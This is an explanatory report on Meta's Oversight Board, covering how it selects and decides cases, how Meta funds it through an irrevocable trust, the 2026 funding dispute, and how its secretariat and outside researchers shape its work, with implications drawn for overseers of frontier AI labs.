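# Staff, research and information requests at Meta's Oversight Board, and what they imply for overseers of frontier AI labs

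## What the Oversight Board is and how it decides a case

The Oversight Board is a group of part-time outside experts who review Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It had 20 members in mid-2026. Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings on posts, but only to answer publicly when the Board advises it to change a rule.

The Board's members have other jobs, and Meta holds most of the facts they need to judge it. An overseer of a frontier AI lab would have the same problem. (A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, and an overseer is a body outside a company's management that is charged with reviewing its conduct.) To address this problem, the Board has a full-time staff that prepares the cases, and its members can put written questions to Meta.

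### Origin, members and jurisdiction

In 2018 Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) faced criticism for doing too little about harmful content and for removing too much. Hate speech on the platform had contributed to violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal had exposed the personal details of millions of users. Users also complained that Facebook took down political speech, art and satire under vague rules, often without telling them which rule they had broken or how to appeal. According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, people inside the company had accepted that executives should not make decisions about content alone.

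Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, set out the idea for the Board in November 2018, and the company published a charter in September 2019. In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board*, Harris announced on Facebook's behalf that the Board would have 40 members and would take its first cases early in 2020. The Board did not begin taking cases until October 2020. It published its first five decisions in January 2021, overturning Facebook in four of them. It now has only half the planned number of members, though this is within the range of 11 to 40 set by the current charter (Oversight Board, 2023).

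The Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* lists 20 people. Thirteen of them trained in law or teach it, including a former US federal appeals judge and a former vice president of the European Court of Human Rights. Most of the others come from journalism or politics, such as Alan Rusbridger, who edited *The Guardian*, and Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark. Members serve three-year terms and can stay for up to nine years. Facebook picked the first co-chairs and chose the other founding members with them, but Meta has had no part in selecting members since April 2023. *Oversight Board Leadership Update* announced in spring 2026 that Khaled Mansour had joined Carozza and San Martín as co-chair.

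Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust that the company set up in 2019. The trust owns a limited liability company (LLC) that employs the Board's staff and holds the contracts with Board members.

The Board's jurisdiction has grown in steps. In October 2020 users could appeal only if Facebook had taken their content down. Facebook's *Oversight Board to Start Hearing Cases* (2020) attributed this limit to the way its moderation systems worked. According to the Oversight Board's *How we do our work*, in April 2021 the Board began accepting appeals against posts Meta had left up, in October 2022 it gained the power to apply warning screens, and in February 2024 its jurisdiction expanded to Threads. In 2026 a pilot extended it beyond single posts for the first time, to Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts.

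Under the Oversight Board's June 2025 bylaws, the Board cannot review anything on WhatsApp or Messenger, Instagram direct messages, Marketplace listings, or decisions that Meta makes on intellectual property grounds or to meet a legal obligation. It also cannot take a case if a ruling to allow the post could expose Meta or the Board's members to criminal liability. Meta can lift the exclusions of services and content types, but the Board cannot do so by itself.

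### From appeal to published decision

A standard case, the ordinary kind, can begin with a user or with Meta. Two recent cases show the two routes.

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video, apparently made with AI, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seems to welcome refugees even if they commit rape. The councillor and a second person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. Both appealed to Meta, and the video stayed up, still without human review. The second person then appealed to the Board (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). Anyone who posted or reported an item can appeal to the Board within 15 days of Meta's final decision.

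The second route is a referral by Meta, meant for significant and difficult cases, in which the post has real-world impact and there are strong arguments both for removing it and for keeping it. For example, in August 2025 a German news agency posted a photograph of a passport that a Russian activist had torn up at a press event. The personal details were legible, and Meta's privacy rules forbid posting such details, even one's own. Meta's policy specialists left the photograph up because they considered it newsworthy, but the company asked the Board whether the rule should be more flexible for protest.

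The Board can hear only a small number of the cases that people send it, so its staff, the secretariat (called the "administration" in the bylaws), first sorts them. Case managers review the submissions using criteria from the case selection committee, a rotating group of Board members. They assemble the material, sort cases by type of violation and summarise the posts. The committee then chooses cases by majority vote within 90 days of the appeal or referral, and a majority of the full Board can override its choice. The Board's announcement *Passport Case to Assess Personally Identifiable Information and Expression on Platform* lists its priorities as cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies.

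Under the charter, the secretariat's staff selects a pool of cases, following procedures that the Board sets, and the Board chooses from that pool. An appeal that the staff leaves out is unlikely ever to reach a member.

Once the committee has chosen a case, the Board announces it and invites public comments. For the passport case, the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) was open from January 15 to 29. The secretariat assigns the case to a panel of five members, at random as far as availability allows, including at least one from the region the post mainly affects. The Board does not publish the panelists' names.

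The panel works from a case file delivered through software that Meta builds and maintains. The file contains the user's statement, if there is one (the German news agency did not reply), Meta's history of the case and its reasons for the decision. In every case, Meta must supply certain basic information, including the post, where it appeared and what Meta's reviewers did. The panel can also call on outside experts and ask advocacy groups for briefs.

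At this stage, the panel may send Meta formal written requests for information beyond those basics. The information must be reasonably required for the decision, and Meta may decline a request on grounds listed in the bylaws. Case managers coordinate the material that comes in.

In the passport case, the Board asked Meta how it enforces its privacy rule, how many reports of unwanted disclosures it receives and how often it has granted newsworthiness exceptions to that rule. The Oversight Board's *Showing Passport Biodata in News Reporting* says Meta responded to all the questions. Meta told the Board that it has no classifier, or automated detection program, dedicated to finding personal information, which the Board could not have learned from the photograph. But the decision's summary of Meta's submissions doesn't give the number of reports. It says only that they "occur regularly" and that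 a small fraction need immediate attention. Readers therefore can't tell how complete the responses were from the statement that Meta responded to every question.

Deliberation is private. All five panelists must take part, and none may abstain. They aim for consensus and otherwise decide by majority, and the decision sets out any dissenting views. The Board split on both of these cases. In the passport case, a majority agreed with Meta that the photograph should stay because the activist had destroyed the passport in front of cameras as a political act, while a minority thought the risk of fraud and identity theft outweighed the public interest. In the councillor's case, the majority found that the video accused refugees, as a group, of serious crimes and so broke Meta's rule against hate speech, while the minority thought the video targeted the politician's supposed views.

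The panel's draft then goes to the whole Board. Any member may comment, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. If the decision involves personal information about someone who has not agreed to its release, Meta has about three days to check the text for privacy, but it may not alter the substance. The secretariat then publishes the decision on the Board's website.

For a standard case, the Board aims to finish within 90 days of announcing its selection. Meta then has seven days to carry out the ruling. If every step took its full allowance, a little over six months would pass between an appeal and any action on the post. It can take longer, because the 90 days are a target. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) records that the Board selected its first case on a disabled account on January 20, 2026. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*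 (2026) is dated June 4, 135 days later. The ruling on the councillor's video came on September 17, 2026, some ten months after the user posted it. Most of the video's eventual viewers had presumably seen it by then, so rulings at this pace matter mainly for what they establish about Meta's rules.

The Board has a faster track for posts with urgent consequences offline. Meta can request an expedited review, or the co-chairs can choose to expedite a case with Meta's consent. The panel must then decide within 30 days, and the full Board does not vote. The Board issued its first two expedited decisions in December 2023, both on the Israel-Hamas conflict.

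### Binding rulings and non-binding advice

The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. The ruling can require Meta to remove the post, restore it, leave it up or put a warning screen over it. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way, but only where Meta judges that it has the technical and operational capacity to do so.

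The Board's broader recommendations and opinions do not bind Meta. A recommendation is a proposal about policy or enforcement, usually attached to a decision on a case. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but is free to refuse. A policy advisory opinion addresses a general policy, and the Board gives it at Meta's request, separately from any case. In December 2022, the Board issued one with 32 recommendations on cross-check, Meta's program of extra reviews for posts by high-profile users.

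| Output | How it starts | Time limit | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decision | User appeal or Meta referral | Board aims for 90 days from announcing the case | Binding; Meta acts within 7 days |
| Expedited decision | Meta's request, or the co-chairs with Meta's consent | 30 days at most | Binding; Meta acts within 7 days |
| Summary decision | Board selects a case and Meta reverses itself | None in the bylaws | Binding |
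| Recommendation | Board adds it to a decision or opinion | Meta replies within 60 days | Not binding |
| Policy advisory opinion | Meta's request, which the Board may reject | None in the bylaws for the Board; Meta replies within 60 days | Not binding |

Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025 (Turner, 2026). The Oversight Board says Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. That is a high rate for advice Meta is free to ignore, although the percentage gives the same weight to a small wording change as to a rebuilt enforcement system.

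The binding part of the passport decision changed nothing, because the photograph was already up and the Oversight Board let it stay. In its non-binding recommendations, the Board advised Meta to use its newer AI systems to detect personal information and to explain how it weighs the factors that make a post newsworthy. It also recommended that, once the detection works, Meta let adults post their own details as political speech. The Board drew on what Meta had told it about its software when it recommended the detection and the exception that depends on it.

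A panel can often judge a single post from the post itself, the news coverage and the advice of people who know the region. It cannot independently see how Meta's enforcement systems work across billions of posts, though many of its recommendations concern those systems. The Oversight Board acknowledges that although its decisions are independent, it relies on Meta's cooperation, including answers to its questions.

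## Paying for the overseer through a trust

The Board depends on Meta for money as well as for answers, and no other company has publicly offered to pay for it. Facebook placed a trust between itself and the Board to protect the members' independence. The trust protects money the company has already handed over, but Meta decides whether to make each new grant. In 2026 it reportedly told Board members that the grants might end.

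### How the money moves

Facebook created the trust in October 2019 as a non-charitable purpose trust under Delaware law. The trustees of a purpose trust must use its property for a stated purpose, in this case to fund, manage and oversee the Board's operation, rather than for particular people (beneficiaries), as in an ordinary private trust. Delaware lets such a trust run without a time limit (Business Law Today, 2019), so the trust's legal form doesn't require the Board to be temporary.

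Under the Oversight Board's bylaws, the money moves in five steps:

1. Meta pays money into the trust. It cannot take the money back, and the trustees can use it only for the trust's purpose.
2. The trust contributes funds to the LLC, whose managers decide how to invest them.
3. The managers draw up and approve a budget each year. They must consider whether it fits the Board's purpose, reflects operational needs and accounts accurately for the previous year's spending. Any spending outside the budget also needs their approval.
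4. The LLC pays the staff, the running costs and the Board members. Members receive the sum in their contracts every quarter, after the staff certify that they have done the work.
5. The trust reports to Meta. If the Board needs more money, the trustees review the LLC's operations and ask Meta for it.

Meta selects the trustees, who must include three to six individuals and a corporate trustee that handles administration. At the founding, the corporate trustee was Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Company of Delaware. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists six individuals, including a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, a former dean of Yale Law School and a former IBM executive. All six were trustees by August 2023, when they signed an amendment to the trust agreement. Their chair is Stephen Neal, a trial lawyer. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment*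 (2020), the company also chose the chair from among the trustees. It could withdraw that title only if the chair broke the rules of the role and the corporate trustee consented.

In the original design, the Board submitted its budget to the trust for approval. The trustees still serve automatically as managers of the LLC, but since 2025 the Board's co-chairs have served alongside them and helped to write and approve the budget. In the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Neal described this as a way to bring strategy, budget and operations together.

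The change gave Board members a direct but limited say over their own resources. The bylaws allow no more than five co-chairs, so the six trustees whom Meta selected outnumber them among the managers, and the managers can remove a co-chair from that position. Neither trustees nor managers may interfere in the Board's judgments about content, but the co-chairs also decide cases as members of the Board. So the people who lead the Board's criticism of Meta now also have to keep the organization solvent, and only Meta has been willing to fund it.

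Under Article 2, section 1.3.1 of the bylaws, Meta's grant of money to the trust is irrevocable, but Meta uses the trust's reports to decide how much to give in future. The section commits Meta to fund the trust upfront for at least six years, a period that ended around 2025. It sets no minimum for later grants and no deadline for Meta to decide on one. Meta can also amend Article 2 after consulting the Board, as long as the trustees, in their role as managers, consent.

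If Meta hated a decision, it could not take back the trust money that pays the people who wrote it, but it could give less the next time, or nothing. Irrevocability doesn't cover a pledge that Meta has announced but not yet paid, because that money is not in the trust, though the trustees might have some other legal claim to it. The difference between pledged and paid money mattered in 2026.

### What Meta has contributed

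Facebook announced its first contribution, of $130 million, in December 2019. Harris (2019) wrote in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* that the money would pay for costs such as offices, staff and travel. He expected it to last at least two full terms of Board membership, or about six years.

Meta added to it much sooner than that. On July 22, 2022, it announced another $150 million, which the Oversight Board confirmed was on top of the original $130 million. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) describes this as a three-year commitment. The first grant came to roughly $22 million for each year it was meant to cover, and the second to $50 million.

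The figure for 2024 is less clear. Neal wrote that a $30 million contribution would keep the Board funded through 2027. But Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), citing a Board blog post, put the 2024 commitment at $30 million or more a year for three years, or at least $90 million in total. heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* gives at least $30 million in all. Neal is probably the best source on Meta's contribution, since he chairs the trust that receives the money. The Reuters figure may be the Board's planned yearly spending, part of which could have come from money already in the trust.

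The Board gave no amount when it announced the latest contribution on May 28, 2026. The $13 million figure comes from the press. heise credited it to Reuters among others, and the news brief *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) took it from the technology newsletter Platformer.

| Announced | Amount | Meant to last | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $130 million | About six years | $130 million |
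| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years | $280 million |
| 2024 | $30 million | Through 2027 | $310 million |
| May 2026 | $13 million (reported) | Through 2028 | $323 million |

Press reports give a lower total. In April 2026, Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* put it at more than $280 million, and Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, repeated that number on the day of the May announcement. That figure is exactly the sum of the first two contributions, so it appears to leave out both the $30 million from 2024 and the new money, though it is correct as a minimum. If Reuters is right that the 2024 commitment was $30 million every year, the total is at least $383 million.

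Whichever total is right, the money has become tighter. The first three contributions, $310 million, were supposed to last from the end of 2019 to the end of 2027, an average of about $39 million a year before any investment income. The reported contribution that extended the funding by one year was $13 million, a third of that average. The trust may have savings or other payments to draw on, so this isn't necessarily the whole budget for 2028.

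### The funding dispute of 2026

Neal reported that the Board had already made "targeted budget cuts" in 2024, when appeals rose by 33% to more than 558,000.

In Meta's half-yearly report of March 19, 2026, Turner called the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight." Two weeks later, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signaled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and had told Board members it might stop paying altogether after 2028. Staff were expecting more layoffs. Meta and the Board were negotiating a compromise, and one option was a break with Meta, after which the trust would set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms. According to Tech Brew's summary of the story, *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”*, ending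 all funding was not Meta's preferred outcome, but it was unclear what the Board would have to change to get more money.

It is puzzling that Meta could reduce the Board's funding in 2026, because Neal had written that the 2024 contribution secured operations through 2027, and Meta cannot withdraw money from an irrevocable trust. Perhaps Meta had pledged some of the money in installments and then paid less than the Board expected. Or perhaps the managers cut spending to make the existing money last once they knew less was coming. In the second case, the trust would have worked as designed, but the prospect of a smaller grant would still have shrunk the Board's budget while the trust had money left.

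Engadget's report later in April supports the idea that Meta pays in installments. A source familiar with the Board said Meta had handed over only half of "the smaller tranche of 2028 funds" while talks continued about the Board's future, including whether it could work for other companies. If the source was right, Meta was holding back money for 2028 during a negotiation in which it had other interests.

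On the record, a Meta spokesperson pointed to earlier reports that the company had committed to fund the Board through 2028 and told Engadget that "nothing has changed". A Board spokesperson confirmed "meaningful discussions" with Meta about the Board's future, but said no decisions had been made and daily work continued. Neither statement contradicts the reported warning, which was about the years after 2028.

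In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza then announced on May 28 that new money would secure the Board's operations through 2028. He said Meta had also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases, answer questions about them, ask for policy advice and respond publicly to recommendations. He thanked Meta's leadership for supporting a body that subjects the company to more scrutiny than other companies have accepted. He did not say whether the money included the unpaid half of the 2028 tranche, and he made no promise about 2029. The news brief on Platformer's follow-up report noted that the new money did not necessarily change any plan to end funding after 2028.

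There is good evidence that the Board has money through 2028 and that it spent the spring negotiating its future with Meta. Reports of the reduction in 2026, the warning about later years and the partial payment come only from unnamed sources. They are plausible and fit the size of the top-up, but Meta has not confirmed them.

### Whether the Board is financially independent

Meta and the Board base their claim of independence on the distance between Meta and individual members. Meta's *The Oversight Board decides if content should stay on Facebook and Instagram* points out that Meta employees and their spouses cannot join the Board, and that Meta cannot fire members. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. The LLC pays members under contract, so voting against Meta does not change their pay.

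The Board's behavior gives this defense some support, because a Board that was afraid of its funder would probably have criticized Meta less. In May 2022 it publicly called Meta "disappointing" for withdrawing a request for advice about the war in Ukraine, and two months later Meta announced the $150 million. In April 2025 the Board sharply criticized Meta for ending fact-checking in the United States and loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. In March 2026, with its future funding in doubt, it warned that Community Notes, the crowdsourced system that replaced the American fact-checkers, could pose serious human rights risks if Meta expanded it globally.

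Critics look at the institution instead of its members. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, describes the Board as a body that "exists at the whim of its creator", with no legal authority behind its decisions. Engadget observed that Meta has always controlled how much influence the Board can have. Money is only part of that control. Platformer's sources said Meta's referrals of cases and policy questions had also slowed, and a trust cannot protect the Board if Meta stops making them.

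The defenders are more convincing about particular rulings, since Meta has no obvious way to punish a panel for one decision. But the critics are more convincing about the Board's survival. The danger comes at renewal, when the co-chairs and trustees know that the company they have been criticizing will judge how effective they have been. Any effect would be hard to detect from outside, because it might be a case the Board didn't select or a recommendation that someone thought too risky to make. The episodes above show that members still criticize Meta in public, but not what they decided to leave out.

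It is also unclear whether Meta was punishing the Board in 2026. Platformer attributed the threat to shifting priorities and budget pressure. Meta was then moving moderation work to automated systems and looking for savings to pay for AI infrastructure. An overseer funded by discretionary grants can lose its budget because of its reports or because the company needs the money for data centers, and the effect on its work is the same.

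### The search for other sources of money

A second funder would reduce this dependence, and Platformer reported that Meta had long encouraged the Board to find one. But the Board needs Meta's agreement to change its governing documents before it can take on another client. By April 2026, Meta had not said whether it would let the Board work for AI companies, some of which now compete with Meta.

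Meta had been more willing earlier, when it readily agreed to amend the documents so that the trust could fund Appeals Centre Europe, a new organization to mediate disputes over content moderation in Europe. Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* credited the trust with creating the organization and presented it as a sign that the Board's influence was beginning to reach beyond Meta's platforms.

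The Centre diversified the trust's activities more than its income. The trust now supports work that is not only about Meta, and it has experience of setting up a second institution, which would be useful if the Board ever broke away. But the new body was an expense for the trust and did not bring the Board another funder. In the spring of 2026, the Board was still negotiating only with Meta.

### A fixed endowment or periodic top-ups

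Meta could have avoided these negotiations by giving the trust an endowment large enough to fund the Board from investment returns. Delaware law would have allowed it, but the cost is an obstacle. If the trust could safely spend 4% of its assets each year, a common rule of thumb for endowments, it would need $750 million to support an annual budget of $30 million. The $323 million that Meta has contributed would support only about $13 million a year, even if the trust had received it all at the start and spent none of the principal.

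A company may also have good reasons to prefer top-ups. In 2019 nobody knew whether the Board would work, how many cases it would hear or how large a staff it would need. If it had failed, Meta's irrevocable gift would have been stuck in the trust. Regular renewals give the managers a reason to control costs, and they let funding grow with the work, as it did in 2022. An endowed Board could become slow or complacent, and outsiders would have little power to object.

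Top-ups are a problem because Meta funds the Board and is also the company the Board reviews. Meta has a legitimate interest in whether the Board spends money well and an obvious interest in whether the Board embarrasses it, and it can act on either by giving less money. The bylaws don't separate these interests. Under them, Meta judges the Board's "operational and procedural effectiveness", but it doesn't have to publish that judgment or give reasons for a cut.

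The length of each commitment matters too. The 2019 grant let the Board go about six years without asking for more money, while the 2026 grant extended its funding by only one year. Such short funding makes it hard to hire good people or begin a long investigation, and the Board soon has to ask again.

A rolling commitment would cost much less than an endowment. Meta could, for example, keep four years of spending in the trust and pay for one more year each January. Meta could still stop paying, but the Board would then have four years of money that Meta could not take back, enough to finish its cases and say publicly what it thought of the decision.

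## Staffing the secretariat and hiring outside researchers

At the last public count, the secretariat had 70 full-time employees, more than three for each part-time Board member. It also buys research and translation from outside firms. The members make the decisions, but they rely largely on material that others have found, translated and summarized.

### What the staff do

The Oversight Board's bylaws require the secretariat to have an executive director and case managers. Employees or contractors can do the communications, legal, administrative and personnel work, and the size of the staff can change with the Board's needs.

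The executive director hires and runs the staff, consulting the LLC's managers about some senior posts. The director must also provide the Board with enough legal and operational support and access to outside experts, and make sure that staff develop and document each case properly. Facebook appointed the first director, Thomas Hughes, in January 2020. He had led Article 19, a British media-rights organization, and was one of 70 people who signed a 2018 letter asking Facebook to consider the worldwide effects of removing posts, according to Abril (2020), in *Facebook’s board for ruling on questionable content takes shape*. His successor, Daniel Eriksson, started in February 2025 after serving as chief executive of Transparency International, the anti-corruption group.

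Case managers do the most work on any single case. They sort appeals and gather information, and they can take notes while the panel deliberates, but the bylaws make the members responsible for writing the final decision.

Other staff contribute at particular points:

- Policy staff work on the wider questions that cases raise. In a 2026 report on AI, the Oversight Board credited its Deputy Head of Policy and its AI and Automation Lead, along with one Board member, with leading the research.
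- Lawyers support the Board as a whole, and the bylaws don't give them a specific task in a case. In early 2025 the Oversight Board used a legal recruitment firm to look for a general counsel.
- Data staff come in mostly after the decision, to check whether Meta has done what it agreed to do. Naomi Shiffman, who led this work, said in Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board* that nobody had expected such detailed tracking when the Board began.
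- Communications staff prepare the text for readers. An advertisement on GrabJobs for a head of editorial, on a 12-month contract, included overseeing the copyediting of decisions and the drafting of case summaries. Most people who read about a case probably read only the summary.

The Board advertises jobs openly and also recruits through search firms. In its privacy notice for job applicants, the Oversight Board (2024) said it sometimes fills a role through a university or a professional employer organization, a company that formally employs people on another organization's behalf. So the LLC may not directly employ everyone who works inside the secretariat.

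### Who does the research

The bylaws don't create a case researcher position. Case managers assemble the facts and policy staff study the rules, but 70 people can't know the politics and slang of every country where Meta has users. The Board can get outside knowledge in three ways.

A panel can ask a global pool of academics, linguists and other specialists questions, such as what a phrase means in a particular region. The Board decides who belongs to the pool. A panel can also ask advocacy or public interest groups for issue briefs, which should reflect a range of perspectives. After consulting the lead co-chair, the executive director can buy research from a firm.

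The Oversight Board also gets outside information from public comments, which require no contract. It received 3,250 of them in 2024. Their quality must vary, but they have sometimes led to serious investigations. In a 2021 case about a shared Al Jazeera post, commenters claimed that Meta had removed Palestinians' posts disproportionately. The Board urged Meta to hire an independent body to investigate, and Meta commissioned the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR's 2022 report found that Meta's moderation appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2022*. The inquiry was much larger than the Board's own staff could easily have run, but BSR was working for Meta rather than for the Board.

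Published decisions usually end with a note naming the firms that helped. The Board's January 2023 decision on an Iranian protest slogan is a good example. Its note credits four outside organizations:

- a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on social scientists and a large network of country experts;
- Duco Advisors, a consultancy that works on geopolitics, technology and the safety of online platforms;
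- Memetica, which does open-source research (research using publicly available material) on social media trends;
- Lionbridge Technologies, a language company.

The case depended heavily on translation. Meta had removed a post containing "Marg bar Khamenei", a slogan against Iran's supreme leader at the time. The phrase literally means "Death to Khamenei", but Iranian protesters commonly use it to mean "Down with Khamenei". The Board ruled that the post should stay up, and Meta then allowed the slogan in the context of the protests. A panel with only the literal translation could easily have taken the slogan for a threat.

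The note names the suppliers but does not include their reports or match each firm to a finding. Readers can see that the Board sought independent advice but cannot check it or tell whether the experts disagreed.

The Board now routinely uses this kind of outside help. Bhattacharya wrote in *Meta's Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge* that it relies on professional translation services and briefings on the context in each country. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, told her that AI had greatly increased the volume, speed and linguistic range of the problems the Board must watch. Adams thinks the Board needs either more members or stronger support for them, including research and regional advice.

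### From 30 planned staff to about 80, then 70

In January 2020 Facebook expected the trust to employ 30 to 40 people in the United States and Britain to support up to 40 Board members, or about one employee per member. By the end of 2022 the Board had about 80 staff and 22 members, or more than three employees per member.

| Date | Full-time staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 30 to 40 | Facebook's forecast |
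| End of 2022 | About 80 | Annual report, after hiring finished |
| Shortly before February 2025 | 70 | Announcement of Eriksson's appointment |
| 2026 | No public figure | Reports of expected layoffs |

In 2022, the 80 employees worked in London, Washington and San Francisco and spoke 40 languages between them. Neal wrote that many had unusual expertise in free speech and human rights.

The first known layoffs came in 2024. That April *The Washington Post*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Board had told some employees their jobs were at risk. Recruiting News Network's *Meta’s oversight body prepares to lay off workers* (2024) reprinted the opening of the story, which warned that the cuts could weaken the Board's ability to police the platforms. Neal said the cuts would let the Board concentrate on its most effective work, but he didn't say how many people would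 lose their jobs.

The next staff figure, 70, comes from the Oversight Board's announcement that Eriksson would become director. It suggests that the staff shrank by about ten from 2022, or one employee in eight. The number of layoffs could have been higher or lower, because hiring and resignations also change the total.

Platformer reported that staff were expecting further layoffs in April 2026, but neither the Board nor Meta has publicly confirmed them, and no current headcount is public. The Board was still recruiting at a senior level in the weeks after Meta's top-up in May. Its job advertisement for a *Vice President, Global Communications & Public Engagement* had a deadline of June 10, although one vacancy doesn't rule out cuts elsewhere.

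The Board could settle the matter by publishing its headcount in each annual report. Its British subsidiary files yearly accounts with the government, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for OVERSIGHT BOARD UK (12939032)*, but those accounts would not cover the American offices.

### The workload in 2024

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, including eight cases that Meta referred, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals.

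Even that ratio overstates how often the Board examined a dispute in depth. Of the 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, in which Meta had already reversed itself. The other 34 consisted of 32 standard decisions and two expedited ones, or one for about every 16,400 appeals. (Some decisions cover more than one post, so an individual user's chances were slightly better than this.)

About 1,500 appeals arrived on an average day. Spending one minute on each would take roughly 9,300 hours a year, the working time of five full-time employees. Spending five minutes on each would occupy about 26 people, more than a third of the secretariat, not counting research on the chosen cases. The secretariat therefore can't investigate every appeal and has to sort most of them quickly, by policy, region or some other visible feature.

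The Board's output doesn't simply follow the size of its staff. In 2022, when it received nearly 1.3 million appeals, about 80 employees supported 12 case decisions and two policy advisory opinions. In 2024, a year with layoffs, the Board issued 65 decisions and one policy advisory opinion. Summary and expedited decisions, which it first issued in 2023, made up about half of the 2024 total, but standard decisions also rose, from 12 to 32. Recommendations fell from 91 to 48, though not necessarily because research was weaker, since more than half of the 2022 recommendations came from the two advisory opinions.

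The secretariat seems to have become better at processing cases, but many observers still think the Board hears too few. In December 2025 Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* called the number disappointing and noted that a decision can take most of a year. More case managers would presumably help only up to a point, because five part-time members must still deliberate on every standard case and the rest of the Board must review the draft.

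### How far the staff shape what members see

Staff probably have the most influence before the members see a case, when case managers choose which of more than half a million appeals to send to the case selection committee.

Even being shortlisted can affect what happens to a post. In 2022 Meta reversed its original decision in 32 cases once they were under consideration for selection, while the Board overturned Meta in nine published decisions that year.

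Meta doesn't always change its decision when the Board selects a case. The Oversight Board says that when it brought the fake video of the Scottish councillor to Meta's attention, the company decided to leave it up without an AI label. But if staff pass over an appeal, Meta may never take a second look at the post.

The shortlist also influences the Board's policy agenda. Paolo Carozza, a Board co-chair, told Platformer that rulings on individual posts matter mainly when the Board connects them to wider problems. If he is right, a case manager who puts forward ten posts about deepfakes and none about scams affects what the Board can recommend. In October 2022 the Board chose seven strategic priorities after analyzing the issues in users' appeals, so how staff classify appeals may influence those priorities too.

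Once a panel has a case, staff have less control over it. They still summarize the post and assemble the file, and members who can't read the original language depend on a translation. But the panel's five members have different backgrounds and may notice a gap in the file, and they can ask Meta or outside experts for more information. The other Board members then read the draft decision. The bylaws also forbid the secretariat from interfering with the Board's judgment about content.

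These checks don't help with appeals that never reach the committee, because its members have no reason to ask about a post they don't know exists. The committee must record how many cases people submit and how many it selects, along with their types, but the bylaws don't require it to check how staff sort the appeals. It could do this with little effort by reading a random sample of the appeals staff rejected, perhaps 100 each quarter. If members found many cases they would have wanted to hear, the criteria or the staff's use of them would need to change.

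### Who controls the staff since 2025

In the Board's first years the trustees oversaw the secretariat, which Neal described in the 2022 annual report as a crucial part of their role. The co-chairs gained a share of that authority when they became managers of the LLC in 2025. The trust agreement also changed that year, with a restatement dated June 18 and a further amendment dated December 22 (Oversight Board, 2025).

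Besides working on the budget, the co-chairs now help to set the operating strategy and review the executive director's performance. They also take part in appointing and removing the director. Members who rely on the staff's work therefore have a say, through the co-chairs, in who leads the staff.

The executive director is now accountable to all the managers (the trustees and the co-chairs) for doing the job satisfactorily. The director is also accountable for carrying out the Board's own decisions, such as which cases to hear and which subjects to prioritize, but "in the first place" to the lead co-chair, who acts for the other co-chairs. According to the bylaws, this separate accountability is meant to protect the Board's independence.

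The co-chairs and the managers could disagree over money. Suppose the co-chairs want to hear more cases from Central Asia, while most of the managers want to cut the translation budget. The director has a duty to the co-chairs to try faithfully to carry out the Board's choice, but can spend only what the managers approve. The bylaws require the managers to fund the secretariat adequately for its workload, but don't define "adequately".

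The reform also concentrates power within the Board. A co-chair can now help decide the executive director's future, chair the committee that selects cases and vote on those cases as a panelist. Employees may therefore find it harder to say that a co-chair has misread the evidence. Two-thirds of the Board can vote to remove a co-chair, but the managers must approve the removal.

Meta has no role in hiring staff under the current rules, but it can veto changes to the conflict-of-interest rules that disqualify people from staff jobs and changes to the procedures for reviewing cases. The Board can rewrite the bylaws' section on the secretariat by a two-thirds vote if the trustees, acting as managers, consent.

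### Permanent staff or contractors

The best argument for permanent staff is that Meta has them too. Part-time Board members read submissions from full-time advocates, so they need someone on their own side who knows the subject equally well. The bylaws require Meta to provide an operations case manager, a policy liaison, legal specialists and a product manager for its dealings with the Board. In another job advertisement, *Deputy Oversight Board Liaison*, Meta sought someone with experience in law and advocacy to research appealed cases and explain the company's reasoning to the Board in writing.

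Case managers build up that knowledge over time. One who has worked on several hate speech cases can see that Meta's latest account of its systems differs from what it said a year earlier, and suggest a question about it. A consultant hired to explain Iranian slang has no reason to know what Meta said in a case about Brazil.

Confidentiality is another reason to keep work in-house. Case files can contain personal data, and members may read them only on devices that meet Meta's security requirements. Sharing the full file with an outside firm adds another place it could leak from. But many research jobs don't require the full file. A linguist, for example, can explain a slogan without knowing who posted it.

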